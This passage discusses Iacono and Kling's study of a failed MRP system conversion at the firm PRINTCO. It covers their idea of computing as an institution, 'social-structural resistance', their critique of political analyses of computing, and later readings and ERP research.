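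To explain what makes a computer system like this, Iacono and Kling looked to the "social organization of computing", the technical and social choices about computing that people come to experience as part of their everyday work. A technician in a word processing center has a different job from a secretary who uses the same machine in a department, although a firm doesn't need a center to use word processors.

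They named three sets of determinants. The political ones are who controls new development and equipment purchases, what earns people access to the equipment (such as status or membership of a coalition), and where the organization spends its spare resources. The social ones include who has which equipment and data, how people control and discipline one another's work with the system, how the organization trains them, and what skills they have. The historical ones are the system's past arrangements, the arrangements open to it next, and past commitments that rule some of these out. They cite one of the two 1984 papers for the struggle over new development and for the system's trajectory, and the other for control and discipline.

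Someone who uses computing as a tool can use it as they please, negotiate with few other people, and hope that the next purchase will solve today's problems. When computing is an institution, several groups share control, their arrangements overlap, and a change that helps one may hurt another. A faster computer can attract so much extra work that some users wait longer than before. Iacono and Kling had found tool-like computing only in small groups whose work was separate from their organization's main activities, and giving each department its own machines was not enough to produce it.

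### Why the conversion failed

PRINTCO's managers thought they were replacing one MRP system with a better one. Iacono and Kling believed the managers were also trying, without realizing it, to change how the DP department worked.

The programmers had learned to program on the job, using the language RPG-II. They spent their days on routine reports, which were small, predictable and quickly delivered to the people who requested them. The conversion was long and unfamiliar and produced no visible results for months, so it was hard to fit into a day of short requests.

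The new software was also more sophisticated than the old, and it ran in BASIC, which none of the programmers had ever used. They took classes but learned slowly. The managers looked for programmers who knew both BASIC and RPG-II but found none. They had never tried to hire people who could develop software, because until then the department had only needed to maintain its existing software. They assumed the staff already had the necessary skills or could easily pick them up.

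The old system's close fit to the factory made the job harder, because the new package had to match it. Yet once the managers had bought the equipment, they took what Iacono and Kling call a "laissez faire" attitude to the department that had to make it work. The first DP manager lacked the influence to fight for more resources, and nobody called on the engineers' skills.

Kling and Iacono call this kind of rigidity "social-structural resistance" because it comes from past choices and does not require anyone to oppose the change. Nobody at PRINTCO had to want the conversion to fail. Keen and Markus, by contrast, looked for the people with something to lose. As a general example, Kling and Iacono describe an engineering department that wants programs in Pascal, on a DEC computer, from a DP staff who write financial software in COBOL for a mainframe. The department will probably get poor service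 even if the staff are willing. A finance department would have the same trouble with programmers used to engineering work.

Iacono and Kling concluded from the case that, paradoxically, the more stable and useful a system is, the more trouble an organization may have changing it. People become good at the work they do every day, hire others with similar skills, and arrange their own work on the assumption that things will stay as they are. This leaves them badly prepared for a different kind of project.

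This explanation fits the first conversion well, but so does the simpler one that PRINTCO changed its computer, software and programming language all at once, with a small staff who knew none of the replacements. The project could have failed just as easily at a firm whose old system was unstable and unpopular. To show that the old system's success made the difference, Kling and Iacono would have needed to compare PRINTCO with such a firm. They acknowledged that they were using the case to illustrate their framework, not to test it.

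The second conversion might have helped to decide between the two explanations. Kling and Iacono suggest that even higher salaries might not have attracted software developers, because the firm was committed to a particular mix of technologies. But PRINTCO hired consultants and new programmers for its second attempt. If that attempt succeeded, then money and skills were enough to overcome the inertia, and the paradox would be more about how much change costs than about what an organization can do.

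Inertia also doesn't explain why the managers refused the System 38 but soon bought the IBM 4331, which was the larger machine, as Iacono and Kling note in passing. The 1984 argument that groups compete over who gets to choose explains these decisions better.

Kling and Iacono were more cautious in the journal version, *The institutional character of computerized information systems* (1989). In 1988 they had written that complex systems are "better conceptualized as institutions than as tools". A year later they wanted analysts to consider a system's institutional characteristics "as well as their information-processing characteristics". The weaker claim fits PRINTCO better, because the firm's troubles began partly with a technical problem, though habit and inattention made it worse. The package its managers had chosen would not run on the computer they owned.

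### Four assumptions about politics

Iacono and Kling also criticized earlier political studies of computing, citing Markus and a 1982 book about city governments that Kling had helped to write. They objected to four assumptions, which they had also made, to varying degrees, in their 1984 paper on PRINTCO.

One objection was to the assumption that power is always zero-sum, so that one group's gain must be another's loss. The 1984 paper is partly open to this objection because it starts from the scarcity of computing infrastructure. An hour that a programmer spends on manufacturing's reports is unavailable to the engineers. But the supply of programmers can grow, and at PRINTCO it eventually grew enough for DP to take on projects for other departments.

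They also doubted that rivalry between departments has the same outcome as conflict between managers and workers. This objection barely applies to the 1984 work, because the manufacturing managers and the engineers were in different departments and the paper on social control was largely about the difference between a boss and a colleague. It doesn't fit Markus very well either, since she distinguished losing power to a peer from losing it to a superior.

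Political analysts had also assumed that groups can know beforehand how a system will affect them. Markus's method of predicting resistance depends on a similar assumption. Kling and Iacono had already written in 1984 that the dominant coalition lacked perfect information. A group can campaign for a computer without knowing how it will turn out, and the manufacturing managers plainly did not foresee 18 months of failure.

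The last assumption, that people can turn their foresight into group action, is closest to the 1984 argument, because a campaign is group action. The manufacturing managers could mount one because they shared an interest in MRP and had a committee and authority over DP's budget and staff. The engineers lost out, but the published accounts describe them salvaging computers, not organizing to win a seat on the committee. Iacono and Kling thought most people in organizations are "in the dark about decision-making" and about what they could do to change it. If so, the idea of a campaign describes the winners of such contests better than the losers.

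### Infrastructure and social change

Some designers already tried to consider people and technology together by involving future users in a system's design. Iacono and Kling wanted users to stay involved after installation and thought analysts should pay as much attention to the people who controlled the money and equipment. They offered this mainly as a way to understand organizations and gave little practical guidance.

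By 1993, Kling had turned the argument into advice for systems analysts. He compared computing infrastructure to the cables, sewers and subways that New York's skyscrapers depend on but few people picture when they think of the city. Analysts who chart the flow of information tend to overlook infrastructure. Those who consult users are better at finding out what people want and winning their commitment, but Kling thought they rarely discussed infrastructure either. He advised analysts to begin with the key actors, their incentives and the routines that limit their choices, before asking about the equipment. At PRINTCO, this would have meant asking who could program in BASIC before buying the computer.

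Kling gave some evidence that these supports matter. In his research with Iacono and others, people in groups with the best-developed computer training and advice reported better working lives. This is only an association, since a well-run group might provide both good training and good jobs. Kling also noted that poor schools sometimes struggle to use donated advanced computers. A university department that replaces its PCs with powerful workstations can end up "hardware rich and software poor" if the professors' programs won't run on the new machines.

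In a 1991 article, *Computerization and Social Transformations*, Kling addressed the larger claim that computers transform society. He argued that computerization sometimes restructures social relations and sometimes reinforces existing ones. PRINTCO could illustrate both, since salvaged microcomputers gave the engineers a year of independence before DP regained control over computing.

Woolgar and Grint responded in the same issue of *Science, Technology and Human Values* with *Computers and the Transformation of Social Analysis* (1991). Kling replied, and the exchange continued into 1992, when Woolgar and Grint published "Computers, Guns, and Roses: What's Social about Being Shot?" They disagreed about how far anyone can separate what a technology does from what people think it does. The same question could apply to PRINTCO. Kling and Iacono accepted that the firm had outgrown its first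 MRP system, but a more skeptical researcher would ask whether the system had really reached its limits or the manufacturing managers had persuaded everyone that it had.

### Later readers and later systems

In *On Rob Kling* (2006), Alice Robbin and Ron Day of Indiana University cite the 1984 work for the idea that computing develops through a political process. They trace Kling's approach to symbolic interactionism, a school of sociology that studies how people create and revise social order through their dealings with one another. On this reading, the 1988 paper is less of a reversal than it first appears, because people who negotiate over a system forget, after enough years, that they did so.

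Robbin and Day also describe how Kling extended the study of campaigns beyond the single organization. He and Iacono later wrote about "computerization movements", in which groups promote computing to a whole society and compete over what people believe it will do. This work addressed the ideological side of the 1984 argument, for which the PRINTCO accounts offer the least evidence.

Robbin and Day are mostly sympathetic to Kling, and their reservations concern his method. They write that an emphasis on empirical, problem-driven research dominates his legacy, although he also worked by interpreting texts and concepts. They think his training as a computer scientist encouraged him to look for causes and effects. This is a fair criticism of the 1984 paper. To show how managers made their plans look legitimate, a researcher would have to read their memos and proposals closely and find out how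 other people understood them. Interviews about who bought which computer would not be enough. However, Robbin and Day only interpreted Kling's work and did not test it on another organization.

Research on enterprise resource planning (ERP) comes closer to testing the argument. ERP is packaged software that grew out of MRP and puts the work of many departments into one system. The case study *The influence of ERP implementation on the division of power* (2012) followed a medium-sized graphics company as it installed such a system. The researchers found that ERP changed the division of power between manufacturing and sales, and that this change then influenced people's attitudes, behavior and use of the system.

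This result supports the view that politics continues in the everyday use of a system, and like much of the PRINTCO story, it concerns two departments on roughly the same level. But the researchers asked how a new system shifts power, a question closer to Markus's than to Kling and Iacono's. They also studied only one company, so their result can't show how common such shifts are.

Packaged software raises a further difficulty for the 1984 argument. PRINTCO's managers could decide what their own programmers worked on, and the programmers could alter the old MRP system to suit the factory. A firm that uses a package also depends on its vendor, who decides what the next version will contain and how long to support the current one. A coalition could win every dispute inside such a firm and still have less say over how the system develops than PRINTCO's managers had.
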